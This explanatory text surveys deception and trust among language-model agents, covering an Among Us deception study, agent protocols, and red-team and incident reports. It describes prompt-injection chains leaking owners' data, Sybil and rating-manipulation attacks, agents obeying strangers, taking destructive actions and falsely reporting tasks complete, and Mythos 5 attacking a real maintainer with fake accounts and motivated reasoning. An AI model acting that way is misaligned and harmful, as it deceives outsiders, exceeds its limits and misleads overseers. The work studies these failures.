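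Language models can write any sentence, so they are not limited to a list of message types as earlier agents were. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies how they use this freedom in a text version of the game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to complete. The others are impostors, who kill crewmates and try not to be found out. After someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once they equal the crewmates in number.

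Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players per game. The language model Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Another model, Gemini, then classified nearly 35,000 utterances from the meetings.

Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, made up 91.2% of the utterances classified as deceptive. Another 2.2% were falsifications, such as an invented alibi, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The remaining 6.0% were missing or impossible to classify. None of these kinds of speech reliably predicted who won. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Part of the increase may come from more talking, since every ejection follows a meeting in which all survivors speak.

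The agents rarely asserted facts, so they had few opportunities to state a falsehood. About 98% of utterances were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Impostors asserted facts in 1.7% of their utterances and crewmates in 0.5%. Even if every agent had obeyed FIPA's sincerity condition for "inform", it would have applied to very little of what the impostors said.

The 91.2% figure probably overstates how much the agents were trying to mislead. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had much less reason to deceive, so some of the equivocation may just be Llama 3.2's usual style. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people who classified a sample of 50 utterances agreed on 73%, and Gemini agreed with the human labels on 86%. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright falsehoods but not hedging. That is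 plausible, but they tested only one model, and a stronger one might lie more boldly or more successfully.

### Liars that nobody appointed

The instructions for an impostor in *Among Us* give it a goal that it can hardly reach without deceiving, but do not tell it what lies to tell. Researchers can therefore use the game to study whether a model is able to deceive, what form its deception takes and whether the other players notice. They can also compare what each agent said with a complete record of what it did, which is rarely available elsewhere.

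The rate at which impostors deceive in the game does not show how often an agent with an ordinary job would deceive. A seller's agent told to "sell this item for as much as you can" may profit from a lie, but it can also do its job honestly. A low rate in the game would not be reassuring either, because an agent that speaks vaguely when others are looking for liars might lie outright to an unsuspecting buyer.

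Experiments that leave the choice to the agent provide better evidence. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examined language-model agents that developed their strategies under competition. The agents also wrote reflections, which help to separate deliberate lies from errors. Judging by these reflections, agents given no guidance towards honesty or deception decided to deceive in 80% of turns when using Gemini and 60% when using Qwen. When guided towards honesty, Qwen agents' reflections showed them deciding to stop deceiving at a rate of 90%, but Kimi agents did so at a rate of only 60% and still chose deception at a rate of 30%.

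Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had language-model agents play a game in which they built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural environment. The agents could announce whom they would attack next, and they sometimes made deceptive announcements even without explicit permission to lie. Permission increased deception, mainly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayal. The agents lied less when they received information about the current state of the environment.

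No agent in this game was assigned to lie, but the game still rewarded conflict. An announcement that doesn't match the later attack may reflect a change of plan rather than a lie. The test of intention from structural causal games could help distinguish the two. Researchers could rerun the same turn with the other agents' responses fixed in advance and see whether the agent still makes the false announcement when it has nothing to gain from it.

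## Protocols for language-model agents and what they take on trust, 2024–2026

A language-model agent that buys something for its owner has to find a seller, ask it questions and pay. Since late 2024, companies have published separate protocols for such tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, connects it to other agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, lets it pay. These protocols rely on checking who is communicating and what that party may do. Unlike KQML and FIPA ACL, they do not define a message by what its sender believes.

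### Tools that describe themselves

In MCP, a program called a server offers tools. The agent's software, called the client, reads each tool's description and calls the tools it needs. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

A server can label each tool with yes-or-no hints, such as whether it only reads data and whether its changes can be destructive. A client might skip asking its owner for approval before calling a tool labeled read-only. A dishonest seller could exploit this by labeling a "check stock" tool read-only even though every call also places an order.

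The designers discussed this problem before they adopted the labels. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server. The designers compromised by calling the labels hints and requiring clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive.

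The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers repeated in March 2026 that an untrusted server can lie. They advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. FIPA had mentioned insincere agents in a footnote and placed them outside its standard, whereas MCP's rules for clients take into account that a server may lie. In practice, most clients are less strict than the rules and treat any installed server as trusted, without further distinctions.

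### The agent card

A2A lets one agent give work to another. According to Ghumare's (2026) builder's guide, *A2A v1.0*, Google published the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A's designers assumed that a client cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. A buyer's agent is in the same position when it deals with a stranger.

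Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes the agent and explains how to reach it. The A2A specification requires a name, a description, a version, at least one address and a list of skills, among other fields. The organisation that provides the agent is an optional field. A seller's card might list this skill:

```
"skills": [{
  "id": "stock-check",
  "name": "Stock and price check",
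  "description": "Gives accurate, up-to-date stock and prices.",
  "tags": ["stock", "price"]
}]
```

The seller writes this description itself, including the word "accurate".

### A purchase from card to payment

Suppose the buyer's agent finds this card, asks about item 17 and pays 40 euros using AP2.

| Step | What software can check | What the buyer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the seller's card | The website's certificate | The seller's skills and honesty |
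| Verify the card's signature, if it has one | That nobody has changed the card since the key's holder signed it | That the card was true when signed |
| Send the question | The buyer's credentials and permissions | That the seller will not misuse the question |
| Receive the answer | Its format and the task it belongs to | That the item is in stock at 40 euros |
| Pay | That the buyer's owner authorised the payment | That the seller intends to deliver |

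The buyer's agent can fetch the card from a fixed path on the seller's website, find it in a catalogue, or use an address its owner configured. The specification requires an encrypted connection in production and recommends that the client verify the website's certificate. The certificate shows that the agent has reached the website it asked for, but a thief can get one for its own website.

Signing the card is optional. The signer converts the card to a standard form, in which the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text with a secret key. The client rebuilds the text and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the seller's address after signing. But the signature can include the location of the public key, so a dishonest seller can sign a false card with its own key and pass the check. Ghumare therefore treats identity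 as a separate question. After verifying the signature, the client still has to decide whether to give work to the organisation that holds the key.

Next, the buyer's agent sends its question along with any credentials the seller requires. The seller's server must authenticate every request as its card requires, and must show each client only the tasks that client may see. These rules, among the strictest in the specification, keep one customer from reading another's orders, but they give the customer no way to check whether the seller is honest.

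The seller's agent might send this answer:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-17",
    "contextId": "purchase-1",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "answer-1",
      "parts": [{"data": {"item": 17, "inStock": true, "euros": 40}}]
    }]
  }
}
```

"Completed" is the seller's own report that it has finished answering. The standard format does not show whether "40 euros" is an offer or only information, an ambiguity Singh had pointed out in price quotes. A2A lets two agents agree on an extension that would remove the ambiguity, but a buyer's agent cannot count on an unfamiliar seller to support one.

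AP2 handles the payment. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes its central element as a mandate, a signed record of what the owner has authorised. The mandate can include a spending limit, a summary of the purchase and whether a person was present. The agent presents it with the payment but does not handle the card details. If the owner has authorised 40 euros for item 17 and the seller charges 65, the mandate is evidence of the overcharge.

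The mandate proves authorisation but does not show that the agent had good reasons to buy. The owner's authorisation is still valid even if the seller's agent falsely claimed that only one unit was left. Hu and Rong make the same point about a model that invents facts. As of November 2025, AP2 also relied on lists of approved participants, so its early users operated in a semi-open society with a gatekeeper.

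### Where the sincerity condition went

Under FIPA ACL, a seller's agent that sent "in stock" after finding no units in its record misused the "inform" message, but the same lie is a well-formed answer in A2A. The A2A specification does require an agent's card to state its addresses and connection methods accurately, and a client can test those by connecting. Such rules meet the standard Singh and Wooldridge set, because an outsider can find out whether an agent complies.

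The buyer's agent still has to choose a seller, and it does so by reading descriptions. A2A does not define what skills mean. Each skill consists of a name, a description, tags and examples, so, as Ghumare notes, a language model or the client's own routing table has to match an agent to a task. KQML and FIPA ACL messages, by contrast, could refer to a shared ontology. Ghumare tells builders that the examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation. A model choosing among ten sellers may therefore pick the one with the best-written card.

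Smith's contract net also relied on self-descriptions, but unlike the machines in that network, a seller's agent has an owner who profits if it exaggerates.

The assumption of sincerity has therefore largely moved from the definition of messages to agents' descriptions of themselves. It is weaker there because A2A does not require a client to believe an agent's card. Hu and Rong recommend using such descriptions only to select candidates for further checks. A client that skips those checks is assuming sincerity again, though no standard requires it to.

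So far, few public agents offer cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for them on the websites and services listed in a large catalogue of software interfaces. Of the 22,341 hosts in the catalogue, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers had a card. Some cards led to MCP servers because their publishers wanted a standard way to describe a service and had no particular interest in A2A. The count misses agents that companies use privately. Hu and Rong think A2A works best in those private settings because the participants already know each other.

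### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong compare six ways in which a protocol can give one agent grounds to rely on another.

| Model | What the buyer's agent relies on | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A verifiable credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless or compromised, and the credential may be out of date |
| Claim | The seller's description of itself | Nobody has verified it, and the seller has little incentive to be truthful |
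| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what a program did | It is expensive and works only for tasks that someone can specify and check |
| Stake | A deposit that the seller loses if it cheats | Someone must establish fault, the gain may exceed the deposit, and poorer owners may be unable to pay |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier dealings | Raters can lie or collude, cheats can change names, and newcomers have no record |
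| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | The limits also restrict useful work, and an agent may get around them |

A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, and uses website certificates and access tokens as credentials. AP2 adds signed proof of what the owner authorised.

Proof gives the most certainty, but only about the computation it covers. It could show that the seller's program read "200 units" from its record, but not that the units were in the warehouse.

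A deposit deters theft only if the seller expects to lose more than it can steal. Suppose a seller deposits 100 euros and loses it when a buyer proves a theft. Stealing a single payment of 40 euros is unprofitable if the buyer is sure to prove it. If buyers can prove only one theft in four, the expected loss is 25 euros and the theft is profitable. Even when proof is certain, a seller that takes 40 euros from each of three buyers before the first complaint gains 120 euros and loses 100, so the deposit would have to grow with the number of open orders.

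Reputation is less reliable for language-model agents than it was for earlier agents. A seller's agent with an excellent record may act differently if another agent's message manipulates it. An owner can also replace the agent's model, in which case the old ratings describe different software. Hu and Rong suggest reassessing an agent after its model or owner changes.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough and propose four levels of protection. A question about stock could rely on claims and credentials. A small, reversible payment would need a signed authorisation, narrow permissions, a receipt and perhaps a small deposit. Expensive transactions would require strong proof, and decisions that could lead to deaths would also need human oversight. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on a comparison of designs, and they did not test whether the combined mechanisms stop dishonest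 agents.

### Half a million entries in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard meant to provide trust among strangers without a central authority. It is designed for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent's services. A reputation registry collects ratings, and a validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can register an agent. Each identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it, apparently along with its ratings.

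In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
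| Rated agents with no valid rating once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

In their summary, Xiong and colleagues call the services live, but their classification required only that the file declare a service. The share of agents that worked may therefore be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file but declared no service.

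Some empty entries exist because platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out, not because anyone intends to deceive. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. But a buyer's agent that treated the number of registrations as the number of available sellers would still greatly overestimate its choices.

The ratings failed all four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for a trustworthy score.

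- **Ratings must measure the same thing.** Users entered scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenues in the thousands, all in the same field. Even ratings with the label "review" mixed two scales.
- **A few false ratings must not control the result.** To move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs just one rating of (n + 1)t − nm, and the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.
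- **Each rating must reflect a real dealing.** A reviewer can attach proof of payment but does not have to.
- **Manipulation must cost more than it earns.** The median cost was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

The second failure makes a Sybil attack almost unnecessary. In the earlier example of 40 honest buyers who rate a seller at −0.5 on average, the seller needed 21 false ratings because none could exceed 1. Without that limit, one rating of 61 would raise the average to 1. The registry stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but the owner can easily create another address and rate it from there.

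ERC-8004's specification warns that false identities can distort a plain average of ratings, and it requires software that requests an average to supply a list of reviewers to include. Its designers expected other services to rate the reviewers and calculate better scores, and did not offer the plain average as a trust score. Xiong and colleagues answer that the layer for rating reviewers does not exist yet, and that services built on top would still depend on ratings that anyone can fake. The validation registry could supply the stronger checks that Hu and Rong favour, but it had no confirmed deployment on the main networks during the study.

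The registry has kept growing. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, and argues that an entry means only as much as it costs to create. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little use.

### Leaving trust to other layers

The designers of all these systems can reply that a protocol should carry messages and leave trust to something else. An older A2A project page describes remote agents as ordinary business applications, which companies can protect with their existing security systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles and that developers should build consent and access controls into their applications. MCP's maintainers similarly hold that if a proposed label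 is useful only when it is true, access control or the system that runs the tool should provide the guarantee.

Keeping trust separate from the message format is a good choice for a standard. Web browsers and servers use the same protocol for honest and dishonest shops, and shoppers rely on banks, courts and reviews to deal with the dishonest ones. A rule that every agent must be truthful would repeat FIPA's mistake if nobody could test it. The separation also lets a hospital and a game company use the same format with very different safeguards.

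But leaving trust to another layer works only if that layer exists. Two firms with a contract already have one, since each knows whom to sue. A buyer's agent that finds an unknown seller through the seller's agent card has much less to rely on. A2A has no standard registry of agents, and ERC-8004's public ratings can't yet fill the gap, so the buyer's own software mostly has to decide whether to trust the seller.

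Standards groups have concentrated on identity and permission. The July 2026 version of MCP requires a client to check which authority issued a login code before using the code, and ties the client's credentials to that authority. This prevents one login service from passing itself off as another. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, sorted almost forty threats to MCP systems into twelve categories and proposed defences. Five proposals for new or related MCP labels were open as of March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on marking sensitive data and untrusted content.

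An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, which has not been adopted as a standard, proposes verifiable credentials for A2A agent cards. These would let an agent disclose selected facts about itself in a form that others can verify, so a seller could prove that it holds a trading licence without revealing everything else on its card. Credentials would replace some of the card's claims, provided that buyers trust the issuer. Stock levels change too quickly for an outside issuer to certify, so the buyer's agent would still have only the seller's word that item 17 is available.

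## Language-model agents among strangers, 2025–2026

By late 2026, millions of people had agents that could deal with strangers for them. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half. OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts their owners connect. The number of accounts doesn't show how many of these agents deal with strangers, or how often.

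Tests of language-model agents have found three kinds of failure. A hostile counterpart may deceive an agent that is otherwise doing its job. An agent may be too obliging and give a stranger something its owner would have refused. Or an agent may harm outsiders while pursuing the task its owner set. Better checks on other people's agents help against hostile counterparts, but they do not stop an owner's own agent from harming outsiders.

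### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them and pays. Each business's agent has access to the business's prices and amenities, answers questions and proposes orders. The customers and the businesses, which are Mexican restaurants and contractors, are all invented.

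The larger of the two markets has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets all of it and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose those items cost $11 on average, so V is $22. A restaurant that charges $10 and has outdoor seating leaves the customer $12 better off. One that charges $8 but has no outdoor seating leaves the customer $8 worse off, because a partial match counts for nothing. The customer's agent therefore has to find out about amenities as well as prices, and usually has to ask.

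Given only the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total benefit the market allowed. In a more realistic version, the agents wrote their own search queries and read the results in pages of ten. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still did better than simply buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

Customers did worse when agents had more sellers to choose from, though wider choice is the main attraction of an open market. When the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up an agent's working memory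 and produce poor early offers, which the agent then accepts.

All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If three sellers are equally good and the first to reply is ten times as likely to be chosen as either of the others, it gets 10 of every 12 orders. A self-interested seller can exploit this bias without stating anything false, by answering quickly with a mediocre offer.

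Other experiments in the same market included sellers that lied. Some claimed awards and certificates they didn't have, some invented reviews and customer numbers, and some falsely warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others tried to take control of the customer's agent. Bansal and colleagues report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

A customer's agent could catch some of these lies more easily than others. The organisation behind an award can confirm who has won it, but no outside list shows whether a restaurant has 50,000 satisfied customers. A false warning about a rival also harms that rival, which is not in the conversation and can't respond. The simulated agents could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay, but they couldn't consult an awarding body, leave a review or demand a refund. The experiments therefore test how well models judge sellers when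 they have little to rely on except the sellers' own claims. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how later models would perform.

### A live network of more than 100 agents

Hostile sellers were a known danger long before language models, but Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes failures in which non-malicious agents caused most of the damage.

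The tests took place on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents ran continuously, each acting for a person. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent one another private messages, scheduled meetings, made payments, and traded. By the time of the tests, they had weeks of shared history. They used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of GPT-5. Each agent had a reputation score based on other agents' votes, and a low score restricted the tools it could use.

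In one test, an attacker sent a single message to one agent. All six agents in the group disclosed private data from their owners' wallets and passed the message on. It circulated for more than twelve minutes without further help from the attacker, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. The owners also had to pay for the more than 100 model calls that resulted.

Another attack damaged an innocent agent's reputation. The attacker induced a second agent to post a false accusation against it, without approval from the second agent's owner, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. The accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Other agents invented supporting details. An agent that called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" received more downvotes than upvotes.

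This result exposes a gap in the older work on reputation, because an honest majority offers little protection if most of its members repeat what they hear. Yu and Singh's mechanism relies on honest raters outnumbering malicious ones, and its gossip is useful because agents pass on what they have experienced. On Microsoft's platform, agents with no quarrel with the target repeated claims about things they had not experienced and added evidence of their own.

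The attacker also posed as three unrelated parties and persuaded many agents to reveal details of their private conversations. One victim named five agents it had been writing to and summarised each exchange. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. These agents sought confirmation before complying, but accepted it from the attacker's other identities.

This was a Sybil attack that took unusually little effort. Three identities were enough because the victims heard from no honest witnesses. Some agents refused, and one remarked that many voices saying the same thing did not amount to a credential.

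In a further test, an agent revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact over five messages. The attacker never contacted that agent, but got the information through a third agent without the third agent's owner knowing. Even a reliable list of known attackers would not have helped the victim, because the agent it was talking to was not an attacker.

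Microsoft Research doesn't give the share of agents that complied in most of these tests, and the chain of disclosures involved only six agents. The results show that one stranger's message can spread through a network of compliant agents, but not how likely this is. They also suggest that checking agents one at a time can miss the problem, because an agent that forwards a message looks harmless until someone traces where the message came from and where it went.

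### Two weeks with agents that obeyed outsiders

*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, reports on agents with much greater control over their own machines. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could run commands, install software and rewrite its own operating instructions. The agents communicated with people and each other by email and through a group-chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, which the organisers encouraged them to try to break.

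In the eleven case studies, some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own machines, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it responded to a dispute about confidential information by disabling its email program. It did not properly check whether the information was gone.

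In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of its machine showed that it had not. Such a report could be bullshit, an honest error or a lie, depending on what the agent had checked. *Agents of Chaos* does not determine which, and uses words such as "believed" only as shorthand for visible behaviour. In each case, the same information stays exposed if the owner relies on the report.

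An agent that obeys strangers is failing to distinguish its owner from everyone else. The agents could carry out well-defined work, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to hand a decision to their owner. A name on a chat message doesn't prove who sent it, and in one case study an outsider impersonated an agent's owner. Better identification would help with impersonation, but not with an agent that knows it is talking to an outsider and obeys anyway.

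The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example was enough to demonstrate a weakness, so the eleven cases do not show how often agents fail. The study also provides little evidence about agents acting without human direction. People prompted most of the agents' actions, the scheduling software often failed, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work independently.

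### Moltbook and the count of its members

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that admits only AI agents, put agents together on the open Internet without researchers in control. According to *Agents of Chaos*, it had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks. Like the ERC-8004 registry's count, that figure doesn't show how many agents were active or how many owners they had.

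The evidence of dishonesty is weaker still. Microsoft Research mentions, without naming it, an early social network for agents that attracted tens of thousands of them within days and quickly filled with spam and scams. The description fits Moltbook, but Microsoft Research does not report how many posts were fraudulent, how many agents fell for them, how many owners lost money or who was behind the scams. A person can tell an agent what to post, so a scam on an agents-only site may be ordinary human fraud.

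The report is an anecdote, but it supports part of Davidsson's prediction. Dishonest participants arrived within days at a site that almost any agent could join, long before agents there handled much of the world's commerce. The report does not support the stronger claim that agents left to themselves turn to fraud.

### The attack on an open-source project

The best-documented case of an agent harming outsiders began in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The institute was measuring how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Some agents had taken action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 122 runs.

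| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model had wrongly assumed that the project belonged to the network it had to break into. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to press for approval and give baseless assurances that the code was safe. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out.

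Nobody had told the model to deceive. The fake accounts were meant to persuade the maintainer that several independent people vouched for the code, so this was a Sybil attack on a human reviewer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same runs, and the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The conditions of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had explicitly forbidden the agents to use the Internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted limits. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent exceeded the limits even though it had everything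 it needed.

UK AISI found no harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The earliest action dated from 25 July, three days before the alert. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with tests in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also reached real systems. Martin said the causes differed, but in each case nobody was monitoring the agents.

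Davidsson expected malicious agents to come from owners looking for money. The owner here, AISI, was a public institute that did not want to attack anyone. A registry that verified owners would have admitted its agent, and a credential would have confirmed the institute's good name, but neither would have protected the maintainer. Owner responsibility did help afterwards. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, helped remove what the agent had left there, and contacted the people affected. It could do so because it kept a record of each run and was willing to read it.

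Some of the agents also helped one another. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and reused accounts it had left behind. They shared a goal and asked for nothing in return, so they fit the benevolent agent assumption almost exactly. The risk fell on people outside the group, since benevolence among agents does not protect people who don't share the agents' goal.

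### Warnings that came too late

On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic both published investigations into whether Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in simulation. They found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were part of the simulation.

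The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

The model often argued wrongly that a target was simulated, but never wrongly that one was real. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors of both kinds. The institute called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours conclusions that let the model carry on.

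The definition of belief from structural causal games supports a similar conclusion, because it depends on whether the agent would have acted differently given contrary evidence. Mythos 5 attacked about as often when it read in the summary that the target was real, so its statement that the target was simulated does not count as a belief behind the attack. The model may have doubted the summary, which would weaken this argument, but then it should have given sound reasons for its doubt, and it frequently gave invalid ones.

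Anthropic replayed the original run from different points. The figures below come from Infobae.

| Situation in the replay | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Before the attack, with its original notes | Attacked in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack, with a warning in its notes that it could harm real people | Attacked in 13% |
| With the attack under way | Stopped in 2% |
| With the attack under way and evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

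Anthropic called this "momentum". Once the model had taken several steps, its own progress notes convinced it that the approach was sound.

The early warning sharply reduced attacks in Anthropic's replays, but the institute's edits did not. Timing may explain the difference, because the institute's summary described work already some way along. The wording may also explain it, because Anthropic's warning was about harm to real people, while the institute's edits identified the target. A direct comparison would need the same sentence at the same point in the run.

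The last row of the table matters most for the maintainer. A real person who finds an agent attacking has about a one in twenty chance of stopping it by telling it they are real. Limits on what an agent can do therefore have to be in place outside the agent before it starts.

Mythos 5 behaved worst, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They also warned that invalid justifications make agents harder to monitor, because someone who reads an agent's reasoning may accept "the target is simulated" as an innocent mistake.

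### Helpfulness and benevolence

Developers train language models to follow instructions and to be useful to the person who gives them. This could be seen as restoring through training the benevolence that researchers once assumed, but only in one of the two senses that Mohamed and Huhns found in earlier research. The training makes agents ready to accept requests, but it does not create common goals. When an agent hands over wallet data because a stranger asked for it, its owner and the stranger have no goal in common. Davis and Smith's machines could safely accommodate one another because everyone who could send them a request was working on the same task.

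Microsoft's tests and *Agents of Chaos* fit the view that helpfulness makes agents easier to exploit, but they do not prove it, because neither compared agents with more and less training to be helpful. Confusion about the source of a message could produce the same behaviour. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text, and it may fail to keep them apart even if it has no particular tendency to please strangers. Researchers could test this by reliably marking which messages come from the owner. If the agents still obeyed strangers, confusion could not be the main cause.

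Refusing to help strangers would also have drawbacks. In Magentic Marketplace, customers did well partly because the businesses' agents answered their questions about prices and amenities. An agent can be helpful in a transaction without revealing everything it knows. A buyer's agent has to tell the seller how many units it wants and where to send them, but it can withhold the highest price its owner would pay, and the seller can still make the sale.

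Mythos 5 had the opposite fault to the agents that obliged strangers by leaking their owners' data. It kept working for its owner after the stranger it was dealing with had refused. UK AISI concluded that it did so fundamentally to complete its task. Being more helpful to its owner would not have prevented this, because the owner had not ruled out the methods it used. The institute had previously been unsure whether models trained to behave well needed explicit prohibitions.

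Fixing one of these two faults may worsen the other. Microsoft Research recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to refuse instructions that conflict with their owner's intentions. That should protect owners, but a maintainer who says no is also a stranger, and an agent trained to discount all strangers might discount the refusal. Under a better rule, a stranger's message would not be enough to make an agent act, but a stranger's objection would often be enough to make the agent stop doing something to that stranger. This rule would also need limits, because a dishonest seller could object to every attempt to check its claims.

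### Evidence of restraint

*Agents of Chaos* also includes five case studies in which agents successfully resisted. Agents identified a broadcast message that violated their policies, refused to help forge the sender of an email, declined to tamper with data, rejected an attempt at manipulation, and coordinated with each other about suspicious requests. These cases are as selective as the eleven failures, so the two counts do not give a success rate.

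On Microsoft's network, a few agents became more cautious without specific instructions. One began to post warnings about suspicious content, although its owner had given it only a general instruction to protect private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded.

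This is the most encouraging result from the network, because the improvement reached agents that had never encountered the attacks. However, it spread in much the same way as the false accusation, through agents reading a popular post and adopting its contents. A popular post can also make agents more gullible, depending on who writes it, and the attacker had already shown how to get one written.

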